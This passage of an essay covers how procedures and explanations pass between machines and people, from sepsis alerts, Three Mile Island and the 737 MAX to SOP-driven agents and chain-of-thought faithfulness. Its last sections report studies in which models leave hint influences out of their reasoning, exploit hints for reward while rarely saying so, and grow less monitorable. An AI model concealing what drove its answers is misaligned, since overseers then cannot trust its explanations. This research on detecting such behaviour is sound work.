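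These figures exclude patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, who made up between 10 and 30 per cent of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Wong and colleagues left them out on Epic's advice, because the program is unreliable during that hour if no blood count is available. The advice is reasonable for judging the scores, but a nurse in the emergency department still has to look after those patients.

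The number of false alerts also depends on whether evaluators judge the program once per stay or prediction by prediction. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, using a version not tuned to local patients. When they judged the program once per stay, it produced 6 false alerts for every true one and its AUC was 0.86. When they judged each hourly prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, there were 24 false alerts for every true one and the AUC fell to 0.62.

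A vendor and a ward could quote honest figures for the same program that differ by a factor of four, if one counts by stay and the other by hour. The count by stay suits a manager who wants to know how many patients the program will put on a watch list. The hourly count is closer to the experience of a nurse, who has to respond to each alert as it arrives. Tuttle and colleagues argue that counting by stay also makes the program look better than it is, because it ignores false alerts that came too early in patients who later develop sepsis. They admit that the hourly count also depends on arbitrary choices, such as its eight-hour window.

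Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to protect their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUC dropped to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think this is probably because patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alert, and muting then hides the later, useful one. Wong and colleagues also simulated eight hours of muting and found that it greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining alerts were false. They still recommend muting, together with checks by bedside nurses. Neither study observed how nurses and physicians behaved when alerts were muted, so the best muting period is unknown.

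Dutta and colleagues ran the new version in nine hospitals in the north-eastern US without showing its scores to clinicians. At the threshold that best balanced misses and false alarms, it flagged 21 per cent of visits and caught 82 per cent of sepsis cases, but only 11 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis. Even at high thresholds that few patients reached, no more than half of those flagged had sepsis. Dutta and colleagues suggest that future versions could use language models to read doctors' and nurses' notes, which may mention confusion or a suspected infection that the numerical data leave out.

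Better scores do not by themselves show that patients do better. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that alerts from Epic's program improved outcomes. Cull and colleagues reported in 2023 that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44 per cent lower after a hospital introduced the alerts. But they compared patients before and after the change, and used billing codes to identify sepsis. If the alerts made staff more watchful, staff may have recorded milder cases they would previously have missed, which would lower the death rate even if treatment had not improved.

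## Standard operating procedures between machines and operators

The nurse at Duke telephoned a physician about every red card because a written procedure required it. A standard operating procedure is an organisation's attempt to write down in advance the rule that turns a message into an action (*g* in the sepsis example). The people who write it have to guess which messages will arrive, what state the machine will be in, and what the reader will already know.

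### Method, form or boundary object?

Star and Griesemer did not classify procedures, and an SOP has some claim to three of their labels.

A method is something people do, and a written procedure is only one way of teaching it, so the obvious label, methods standardisation, does not quite fit the document itself. The chemical plant's procedure requires the operator to open the cooling valve when the temperature alarm sounds, which an operator can do without knowing any chemistry. But if the night shift learned a different routine from older colleagues, that routine is its method, regardless of the written procedure.

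An SOP can also be a standardised form. Many procedures have spaces for times, readings and initials. Once an operator fills these in, somebody who was not there can compare Tuesday night with Friday night. Like other forms, an SOP may have no space for the operator's suspicion that the sensor is wrong. Many SOPs are never used as forms; a pilot, for example, reads an emergency checklist aloud and puts it back without writing on it.

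Whether an SOP is a boundary object depends on who else uses it. Suppose the plant's procedure gives the operator ten minutes to open the valve. The engineer who designed the cooling system has calculated that the reactor can go fifteen minutes without cooling, and her safety calculation assumes the valve will be open within ten. The operator treats the procedure as a list of steps and, knowing that the valve sticks in winter, sends somebody to it early. A trainer turns the same steps into a simulator exercise with a pass mark of eight minutes, and an inspector checks the log against them. Each of the four has a more specific version of the procedure, but they all go back to the same numbered document when they deal with one another, so it passes the short test for a boundary object.

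A regulator's version of a procedure can contain a great deal that operators never handle, such as the analyses that justify the steps. In a draft plan for reviewing nuclear plants' procedures, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2002) expects applicants to submit technical guidelines based on an analysis of the accidents possible at their particular plant. Applicants that don't rely on generic guidelines must supply the action steps in order, with all the supporting analyses.

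The right label for an SOP depends on how it is used. An SOP that only operators use is a standardised method, and also a form if they fill it in. It becomes a boundary object when other groups build their own work on it. This is probably normal in dangerous industries, where the designers' safety calculations often include an action that a person is supposed to take.

A standard operating procedure is an awkward boundary object. A company can dismiss an operator who departs from the procedure, so the parties are hardly the relative equals that Bowker and Star had in mind. The operator also never sees the calculation that contains the engineer's premise. If opening the valve takes sixteen minutes in January, the operators may know this for years before the engineer does.

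### The valve light at Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened to reduce it, as designed. The valve should have closed within seconds. A light on the control panel showed that the electric power used to open the valve was off, and the operators assumed the valve had closed.

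It had stuck open and stayed that way for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of cooling water escaped, more than a third of the system's capacity.

The light showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position. It looked the same whether the valve had shut or stuck, so no rule for reading it could have distinguished the two. The light worked correctly, since it showed whether power was reaching the valve, but the operators needed to know the valve's position and used the light as if it showed that.

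The operators did have another source of information, a temperature sensor on the pipe that carried away whatever came through the valve. One of the plant's procedures treated 200 degrees Fahrenheit as a sign that the valve was open, and that morning the reading reached 285. But a valve had been leaking slightly for weeks, so the operators were used to the pipe running hot. They put the high reading down to leftover heat, even though the procedure correctly treated it as a sign of an open valve.

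The operators' training made things worse. They had learned never to let the pressuriser, the tank that controls the system's pressure, fill completely, and its water level was rising. Steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water into the tank, but the operators took the high level to mean that the reactor had plenty of water. They cut back the emergency pumps, which had started automatically. If they had left the pumps running or closed a backup valve, the accident would have been a minor inconvenience to the company.

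In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. In February 1978, about a year before the accident, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the manufacturer of both reactors, wrote that operators needed a better *g*, with new instructions on when to leave the pumps on. The company did not get those instructions to its customers before the accident, so the procedure in the control room stayed as it was.

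### Acting without a diagnosis

At the time of the Three Mile Island accident, emergency procedures were mostly event-based. Operators first had to identify the accident, such as a broken coolant pipe, and then turn to the procedure for it. The operators at Three Mile Island could not do the first step because they did not know they had a leak.

After the accident, the industry rewrote its guidelines around symptoms and safety functions. A safety function is something the plant must do no matter what has gone wrong, such as shut down the nuclear reaction, keep the fuel covered with water or carry heat away. With a symptom-based procedure, operators check each function against their instruments and restore any that is failing. The aim, according to NRC's *Task HF4*, is to let operators control an upset without first diagnosing the event that started it. Guidance from the International Atomic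 Energy Agency (IAEA) adds that operators then don't have to spend time on a diagnosis or rely on memorised responses in a complicated event.

The argument about *f* and *g* explains why this is easier. Suppose five different faults can drain a reactor's cooling water, and the remedy for all five is to add more. With event-based procedures, the control room has to produce five distinguishable messages, and the operators have to interpret them correctly before they can look up what to do. With a symptom-based procedure, the operators only need to know that there is too little water, so they can respond even if the instruments don't distinguish the five faults. This also helps with a sixth fault that nobody foresaw, which has no event-based procedure but will still show up as a shortage of water.

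The approach works less well when faults with the same symptom need different responses. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a technical report on the new guidelines, concludes that they could be effective in theory but raises the concern that diverse accidents may share symptoms. A leak through a broken pipe and a leak through a steam generator tube can both lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system, but operators still need to tell them apart. For the broken pipe, they should keep pumping water in. For the leaking tube, they have to lower the pressure and eventually stop pumping, because the pressure forces radioactive water out through the tube.

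According to the IAEA, operators still "diagnose the situation by following a predefined logical process" to select the right procedure. But analysts have worked out the questions beforehand, with time to check them, so less of the work of deciding how to respond to the plant's state falls on a few people in a noisy control room.

A symptom-based procedure is also only as good as the symptom it relies on. If the procedure at Three Mile Island had used the pressuriser level as the sign of enough water, a crew following it would have made the same mistake. Temperature and pressure together were a better sign, because they showed that water in the system was boiling. The operators had both readings, but they had no procedure for combining them.

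### The runaway stabiliser

The Boeing 737 MAX is a harder case, because its pilots had something close to a symptom-based procedure and two of the aircraft still crashed. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

On both flights, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was much too high. A software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), responded by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop it with the electric trim switches on their control columns, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switches.

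The pilots' manual did not describe MCAS. Boeing relied on an older procedure for a "runaway stabiliser", which covers any continuous stabiliser movement that the pilots have not commanded. If the movement does not stop, they flip two cutout switches and move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand. The steps are the same whatever the cause, so by this reasoning the pilots didn't need to know about one more possible cause. This argument for symptom-based procedures was partly right, since the cutout switches did disable MCAS.

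The symptom was hard to recognise. In September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board reported in its recommendations that Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but had not simulated the failed sensor that would activate MCAS. On the real flights, the failed sensor also made the control column shake to warn of a stall, and produced warnings that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Some of these warnings had their own checklists. The procedure described continuous stabiliser movement, but the stabiliser moved in bursts and stopped whenever a pilot trimmed against it.

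In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly within seconds. A US House committee reported in 2020 that federal guidance allowed four seconds for a response, and that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic".

Three airline crews then met the problem in flight. On 28 October, the day before the Lion Air crash, a crew flying the same aircraft with an extra pilot in the cockpit eventually used the cutout switches and flew on to Jakarta. The next day, the captain trimmed against MCAS more than 20 times while the first officer searched for the unreliable airspeed checklist, and neither used the switches. By the time of the Ethiopian flight, Boeing and the regulator had told airlines to apply the runaway procedure. The Ethiopian crew did use the switches, but by then the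 aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. They appear to have restored the electric trim, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Investigators disagree about how much of this was due to the crews. The US board objected that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to the pilots' performance, including how they controlled the aircraft's speed. But the procedure had to work for ordinary crews, and only one of the three crews landed safely, a far lower rate than Boeing had assumed.

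The runaway procedure was a boundary object, much like the ten-minute valve. Boeing used it as a premise in a hazard assessment, the regulator as part of the grounds for certifying the aircraft, and the pilots as steps to remember. The pilots could have tested the premise, but nobody had told them about MCAS, the function it concerned. Leaving MCAS out of the manual also reduced the training that airlines would have to pay for, which gave Boeing and its customers a reason not to reopen the question.

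The aircraft's log was also incomplete after the first of the two Lion Air flights. The captain, who landed safely on 28 October, recorded the airspeed and altitude warnings but not that the control column had shaken for most of the flight or that his crew had used the cutout switches. Indonesia's investigators listed the omission among the factors that contributed to the crash, because neither the maintenance staff nor the next crew could learn what had worked.

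### What a repair record leaves out

Even a complete entry might lack information its next reader needed. Lutters and Ackerman's 2002 field study, *Achieving Safety*, examined such records at an aircraft manufacturer's technical support office, using pseudonyms for the company, its customers and its staff. Airlines fix most damage themselves using the manufacturer's repair manuals, and the office handles cases that these standard procedures don't cover.

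Lutters spent thirteen months there. He followed twenty requests from airlines through the organisation and took notes on parts of more than 210 others. He also conducted over 80 detailed interviews and attended twenty-five weeks of meetings on redesigning the work. The company did not allow audio or video recording, so the quotations come from his notes.

Two groups handled most of the requests in the study. The 27 engineers in Structures dealt with the airlines, and management measured them on speed and customer satisfaction. The 32 in Stress calculated whether a repair would be strong enough. They had no contact with the airlines, so that the wish to please a customer would not affect their judgment. The two groups shared a database of past requests, analyses and answers. Both cared about safety, but Stress analysts judged it by whether the calculation was sound, while Structures engineers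 judged it by whether the particular airline could carry out the repair.

In one case, an airline had damaged the cover over a small engine that supplies electricity on the ground. A new cover would take two weeks to arrive, so the airline asked whether it could use one from a sister model for ten days. Kai, the Stress analyst, found a blueprint missing and printed a new one himself, which showed that the covers differed. He walked down the hall to consult Bud, an engineer in another department, who concluded that the small engine would be unsafe to run with this cover. Kai checked that the aircraft could legally fly without that engine, and approved the repair on condition that the airline put the engine out of use. The airline had its answer by 2:15 that afternoon.

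The official procedure was to reassign the record to Bud's department, whose supervisor would have chosen an engineer. To save time, Kai had gone straight to Bud and put Bud's name in a free-text list of references. Kai's supervisor then edited the record to look as if the official procedure had been followed. Kai also worried that the cover might fit badly on an old aircraft. He asked a colleague to talk the airline's crew through the measurements, because detailed written instructions would have implied that the crew could not do the job. The finished record contained the right answer and a tidied account of how the office had reached it, but omitted Kai's concern about the crew.

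The other main case shows why such omissions matter later. An airline that Lutters and Ackerman call SouthCentral found that a plate joining the tail to the body of a thirty-year-old aircraft had eleven fasteners, although the blueprint required thirteen. Nadya, in Structures, searched the database for precedents. She found one from 1982 that sounded identical, but the record was too sketchy to use and predated the current safety directive. Samir, in Stress, skipped the usual calculations, reasoning that eleven fasteners were enough because the plate had held for thirty years. A senior engineer with authority from the US regulator approved the repair.

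Samir's argument treats thirty years without a reported problem as good evidence, which it is only if the airline would have noticed and reported one. He did not need to write that assumption down. Lutters and Ackerman believe he trusted SouthCentral's maintenance crews to notice and report problems. He had recently dealt with another airline, Marita Air, over a crack in the same part, and had little confidence that it would even order the replacement in time. An engineer who found the SouthCentral record ten years later would learn that eleven fasteners were acceptable, but not that this judgment depended on the airline's maintenance crews. Following that precedent could be dangerous if the next request came from an airline like Marita.

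Lutters and Ackerman call the missing information "meta-negotiation", the continuing and mostly unspoken process by which the staff decide how to read each airline's requests. During the study, a run of careful jobs improved one South American carrier's reputation, while an airline that marked everything as an emergency lost the staff's sympathy. Each record is made at one point in this history, so anyone who reuses it has to work out what the staff thought of the airline then.

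The staff could not write all of this down. The records are an audit trail that could end up in court, so nobody wants to write that an airline's mechanics are unreliable. Lutters and Ackerman propose a modest addition, a note of the airline's or repair station's condition at the relevant date, and would let the engineers draw their own inferences. They did not build or test it, and they caution that this office has an unusual culture. Still, the Lion Air log had a similar gap, because a later reader needed to know what the crew had done and why it had worked, as well as which warnings had appeared.

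### Procedures for software agents

When an organisation gives an SOP to a language-model agent, the translation runs from person to machine, the reverse of the cases so far. People wrote the procedure for colleagues who knew the office, and it now has to be turned into instructions that a program can carry out.

Nakayama, Sota and colleagues (2026), in *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents*, illustrate the difficulty with a procedure for approving expenses. The employee first confirms that the expense is under $250. The procedure does not apply to expenses over $250, and it does not specify what to do if the expense is exactly $250. A clerk would probably make a sensible guess or ask someone, but a program needs a rule. It also needs instructions for where to find the manager's address and which system to send the request to, and the procedure gives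 neither.

Nakayama and colleagues at IBM Japan use the term "skill" for an agent's instructions for a task, together with any code it needs. In their example, an agent reads the SOP and generates a skill that never approves expenses over $250, which implicitly settles how to treat an expense of exactly $250. The skill also has the agent ask who the employee's direct approver is, whereas the SOP sent the request to the manager of the purchasing department, who may well be a different person. An employee would probably notice this change, but someone who read only the fluent new text might not.

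A developer can correct the skill by hand. But if the company later raises the limit to $300 and regenerates the skill from the new SOP, the corrections disappear because the developer made them only in the skill. Nakayama and colleagues call the growing gap between the SOP and the skill "SOP-skill drift".

Their remedy is to compare the skill before and after the developer's edits, extract what the developer added, and sort it. Clarifications, business rules and exceptions go back into the SOP, where office staff can read them. Technical details that developers need, such as which system to call, go into a separate file of contextual knowledge. The agent then generates future skills from both. This resembles the movement Star described between a loose shared version and tighter local ones.

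The change has drawbacks for the staff. The expense procedure more than tripled in length, from 21 lines to 72. It is still far shorter than the 446 lines of SOP and contextual knowledge combined, or the developer's skill of about 1,057 lines. Some of the old vagueness may also have been useful, because it let a manager deal sensibly with an odd case.

Nakayama and colleagues report two rounds of results. In the smaller round, they regenerated skills for three workflows, three times each, and judged that eight of the nine did the same job as the developer's version. The larger round covered eight workflows and 24 trials, with a language model as the judge. The share of skills the model rated equivalent rose from 12 per cent to 58 per cent.

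The rise from 12 to 58 per cent appears to come largely from a change in the judging. With an ordinary prompt, the judge counted many differences as failures, but a prompt that took account of the contextual knowledge allowed it to disregard those that this knowledge explained. The judge also received a report that labelled items by how stable they were when the model ran repeatedly. When Nakayama and colleagues withheld that report, the rate fell to 29 per cent. They accept that the improvement reflects both the value of the knowledge and the effect of the labels.

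Another of their results bears more directly on drift. After they revised the SOPs in three ways, the knowledge they had already extracted covered 79.5 per cent of the new gaps, which would spare developers much repeated work. But a language model had written the expense procedure, the others came from examples on the employment website Indeed, and a developer filled the gaps with help from the system's analysis. The study did not involve people who carry out these procedures for a living, so it is a weak test of whether the method captures what experienced staff know but have never written down.

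### Learning a procedure by watching

Another approach is to record somebody doing the work. Most research on agents at the time was about getting them to complete tasks, but *WONDERBREAD* (Wornow, Narayan et al., 2024) tested whether models could also document and check work. Thirteen people recorded themselves doing 598 short tasks, averaging about eight steps each, on copies of four kinds of website, such as an online shop. They made 2,928 recordings and wrote an SOP for each.

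The results differed sharply between uses of SOPs. Wornow and colleagues scored the writing of SOPs and the checking of recordings with F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of correct answers it finds, and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, scored 0.82 at writing an SOP from a recording and a log of clicks and keystrokes. It found 88 per cent of the steps in the human version, but also added steps that nobody had taken. For instance, a model might tell the reader to go to an online shop's administration page when the recording had started there. That extra step is harmless on a website, but an invented step in a reactor procedure might cause harm.

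GPT-4 scored 0.90 at deciding whether a person had achieved the goal of a task. When it had to decide whether the person had followed the SOP exactly, it scored 0.27 and recognised only 18 per cent of the recordings in which the person had done so. A manager may care only about the goal, but an inspector who has to certify that staff followed a procedure needs the exact steps. The models' rankings of SOPs by quality were also close to random and did not match people's rankings. These scores are old and a poor guide to what newer models can do, but they are still a good reason to test each party's use of a procedure separately.

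In *OmegaUse-SOP*, Xiao, An and colleagues (2026) went on to have agents carry out the recorded procedures. The team, from Baidu and a Chinese power engineering company, worked with PVsyst, a program for designing solar power plants. An expert performs a task while the system records the screen and every click. A model then turns each click into a sentence about what the expert selected and where it was. The expert adds rules and marks which values should change from one job to the next. An agent then carries out the steps one at a time, checking the screen after each.

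Three models were tested on five tasks, such as importing weather data and setting the angle of the panels. Working only from a user's instruction, Qwen3-VL completed one task, Opus-4.7 two and GPT-5.5 three. With the recorded standard operating procedure, all three completed all five.

When Xiao and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL the raw recording without the sentences, it completed only two of five tasks. A recorded click specifies an exact point on the screen and, like Latour's immutable mobiles, can be passed on unchanged. But it is useless if the button has moved, because it doesn't record what the expert was aiming at. Like the repair records, the recording needed an addition before anyone else could reuse it.

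Five out of five is encouraging, but it does not measure reliability. Each result is the best of three attempts, so an agent could fail twice and still pass, which would not satisfy anyone who depended on it. The expert also added some rules after watching the agents fail. If the expert wrote those rules while working on the same five tasks, the scores show that people can refine a procedure until an agent succeeds with it, but not how the agent would do on a new task.

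One of the two added rules is that the agent should click the down arrow to decrease a number and the up arrow to increase it. No human trainee would need this, and an SOP full of such lines would be tiresome for people to read. The other is that if the user asks for a panel tilt of 35 degrees, the agent should use 35 rather than any value in the instructions or earlier inputs. A person watching the demonstration would understand that the expert's tilt was specific to that day's job, but the agent had sometimes treated it as part of the procedure.

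The system's own check may miss this second mistake. After each step, a model compares the screen with the corresponding one from the expert's demonstration and decides whether to continue. This should catch an agent that has opened the wrong window, but an agent that wrongly kept the expert's old tilt would match the demonstration better than one that had correctly typed in 35.

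## Explanations that the machine writes about itself

A collector wrote the label on each bobcat, a company writes its own emergency checklists, and clinicians chose what the cards in Sepsis Watch would show. A language model, however, can write both an answer and the account of how it reached that answer, which people use to decide whether to trust the answer.

Records that people write about themselves can also mislead. The Lion Air captain's log omitted the steps that had saved his flight, but investigators had other evidence of what happened. An operator who asks a language model why it gave an answer often has nothing to compare the explanation with. The model can also produce another explanation on request, in whatever style the operator finds easiest to follow.

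### Plausible and faithful

An explanation is plausible if it convinces its reader, and faithful to the degree that it describes what actually produced the output.

Suppose a hospital asks a language model which of two patients a nurse should see first, and the model always picks the one entered first. It names Mr Hall and explains that his pulse is fast and his blood pressure low. The nurse checks the chart and finds that both statements are true. When a colleague enters the same two patients in the opposite order, the model names Mrs Osei and cites her age and temperature, also correctly. Either explanation would satisfy a careful nurse, but neither mentions that the order decided the answer.

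Checking the facts in an explanation therefore does not test whether it is faithful. The colleague found the problem by changing something the explanation did not mention. An explanation can also be faithful but useless to its reader. A printout of every value inside the network would leave out nothing about the model's state, but a nurse could not use it.

Real models behave like the one in the example. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that models can write reasoning to justify an answer that came from a superficial cue in the prompt, as *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions without adding misleading cues. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory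 questions and justifies it differently each time. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely faithful.

### Planting a hint

The nurse's colleague had to guess that the order mattered. Researchers can avoid guessing by planting a cause themselves. They usually examine the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. The test has four steps:

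1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

The result is a simple fraction:

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switched answers

If a hint changes 200 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 50 of them, the rate is 25 per cent. The rate excludes answers that the hint did not change, because there is no influence to report.

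In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran the best-known test of whether models mention hints that changed their answers. They put six kinds of hint into questions from two standard tests, MMLU (many academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so an operator can't take length as a sign of openness. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates modestly before they levelled off. When training led models to exploit the hints for reward, they mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time.

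Both models are now old. Young repeated the test on twelve models with publicly available weights, from nine model families, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the model mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size made little difference. One model with 32 billion parameters scored 56 per cent, and another of that size scored 81 per cent.

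Young measured faithfulness in two ways. In one, another language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program first searched for telling phrases, such as "the professor believes", and three language models voted on the cases it had not matched. The two methods gave overall rates of 69.7 and 82.6 per cent, and disagreed much more about some hints:

| What the hint claimed about the wrong option | Single judge | Phrase search and vote |
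|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is right | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question mark it as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The 43-point gap for the professor probably arises because the two methods define reporting an influence differently. A model might mention the professor's opinion and then claim to have reached the same answer independently. The phrase search would count this as faithful, but a judge looking for a statement that the answer depended on the opinion might not. A figure such as "70 per cent faithful" therefore means little without the method used to measure it.

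The figures also can't show how much models have improved since 2025. Young's judge gave DeepSeek-R1 74.8 per cent, almost double the Anthropic figure for nominally the same model. Young attributes this to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader standard for what counted as a mention. Comparisons within Young's study are safer, and there the newer DeepSeek and Qwen models were more faithful than the older ones.

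Using a cruder keyword search, Young also found the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young calls this suppression. The term may be too strong, because a final answer is usually a short summary and nobody had asked the models to list their influences. Either way, an operator who sees only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

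A hint test can show that an explanation left out one known cause, but not that the rest of the explanation is faithful, even when the reasoning mentions the hint. Written reasoning may still be useful to someone looking for signs of trouble. Baker and colleagues, whom Young cites, argue that it can be highly informative without exactly matching the model's computation. This usefulness can also decline. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that the new model is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that others are less able to detect what it is doing.

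### What a model can put into words

All of these tests compare one output with another. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) criticized existing faithfulness tests for measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent rather than how the model works inside. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied which parts of its internal state a model can put into words, working mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

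A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer its state is a long list of numbers, *h*. Gurnee and colleagues estimated how a small change to *h* affects the last layer, for the current word and for later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts. This gives a table of effects, *J*. Another table, *W*, which is part of the model, turns the last layer into a score for each word in its vocabulary. Leaving out a scaling step, the calculation is:

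word scores = *W* × *J* × *h*

The highest-scoring words are those that the state generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. When the model reads "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" scores highly in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6, so "spider" was part of how the model reached 8.

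They call this part of the state the J-space, and it typically held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in the model's internal pattern for a concept. To see which part of the pattern the model's reports depended on, they asked it to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped part of its pattern for one item with the matching part of its pattern for another. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest of the pattern did so in only 5 per cent.

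The 6 per cent is a share of variance, which measures how much the numbers differ, not how much they mean, so it does not show that a model can report only 6 per cent of what it knows. The more important result for explanations is that a model can act on information by one route and report it by another.

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When they asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French. When they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages.

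Another experiment used text with lines of roughly equal length. The model could continue the text and break its lines in about the right place, so it must have had some measure of their length. No number appeared in the J-space while it did this, and an intervention on number representations there did not move the line breaks. When asked for the length of a line, the model answered 46, and numbers did appear in the J-space. The same intervention changed this answer to 65.

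The model could therefore express the line length when asked, even though it had been using the length without putting it into the J-space. An explanation written without a guiding question may leave such information out. Two internal states that differ only outside the J-space could then lead to different actions but the same explanation, and an operator reading it would have the same difficulty as the crew who relied on the valve light at Three Mile Island.

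The swaps are artificial, and a model in ordinary use would not usually call a Spanish passage French. They show that what a model reports can differ from what it does, but not how often this happens. The method also finds only concepts that the model's vocabulary can name with a single unit of text, and the researchers cannot make sense of some of the resulting word lists. Outside scientists examined the work before it came out. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of exchanges with one of the researchers, during which Anthropic's report changed partly in response to their questions.

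People can also learn about a model from its J-space, without relying on what the model writes about itself. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to write malicious code, and words such as "secretly" and "trick" appeared in its J-space even on prompts where its visible behaviour was unremarkable. They think such readings could help auditors, but they do not claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough.

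### Whether explanations improve decisions

Faithfulness might be neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to help an operator decide well. Finding out requires comparing the decisions of people who receive explanations with those of people who don't.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. Combinations did better when people alone outperformed the AI, and when the task was to create something. Most of these experiments predate current language models, and the average covers AI help of every kind, so it does not measure what explanations add.

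*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations on 320 people recruited online. Each person made 20 predictions, either about whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was right roughly 70 per cent of the time. A quarter of them saw only the prediction, and the rest also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

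The explanations made no significant difference to people's accuracy, with the type of explanation accounting for about 1 per cent of the variation in scores (partial eta squared 0.009, *p* = 0.44). The type of explanation had a small effect on how often people followed the AI (partial eta squared 0.03, *p* = 0.03), and those who read neutral explanations followed it more often than those who saw only the prediction. In an analysis that Marusich and colleagues had not planned, much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations were less effective at getting people to follow the AI, perhaps because readers found them overdone.

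*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of advice from a system that combines several kinds of data, reached a similar result. Explanations raised "appropriate reliance", the share of cases in which people followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode 40.0 per cent of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.91, 95 per cent interval 0.69 to 1.20).

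Appropriate reliance can rise even if people get no better at spotting mistakes. Suppose an AI system is right in 80 cases out of 100. Without explanations, an operator follows 75 per cent of the correct advice and overrides 40 per cent of the wrong advice, which makes 60 + 8 = 68 good decisions. With explanations, she follows 80 per cent of the correct advice and overrides 35 per cent of the wrong advice, which makes 64 + 7 = 71. She makes three more good decisions because she agrees more often with a system that is usually right. This may satisfy a manager who counts good decisions, but it should not satisfy one who employs her to catch the system's mistakes, because she now catches seven instead of eight.

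The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports three studies, two with visual puzzles and one with logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

In the first study, 27 people tried to work out the missing panel in puzzles. They were right 37.0 per cent of the time on their own and 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer. Adding an explanation left accuracy almost unchanged at 48.8 per cent, but average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. In the second study, which had 100 participants, explanations again brought no significant gain over the AI's answer alone.

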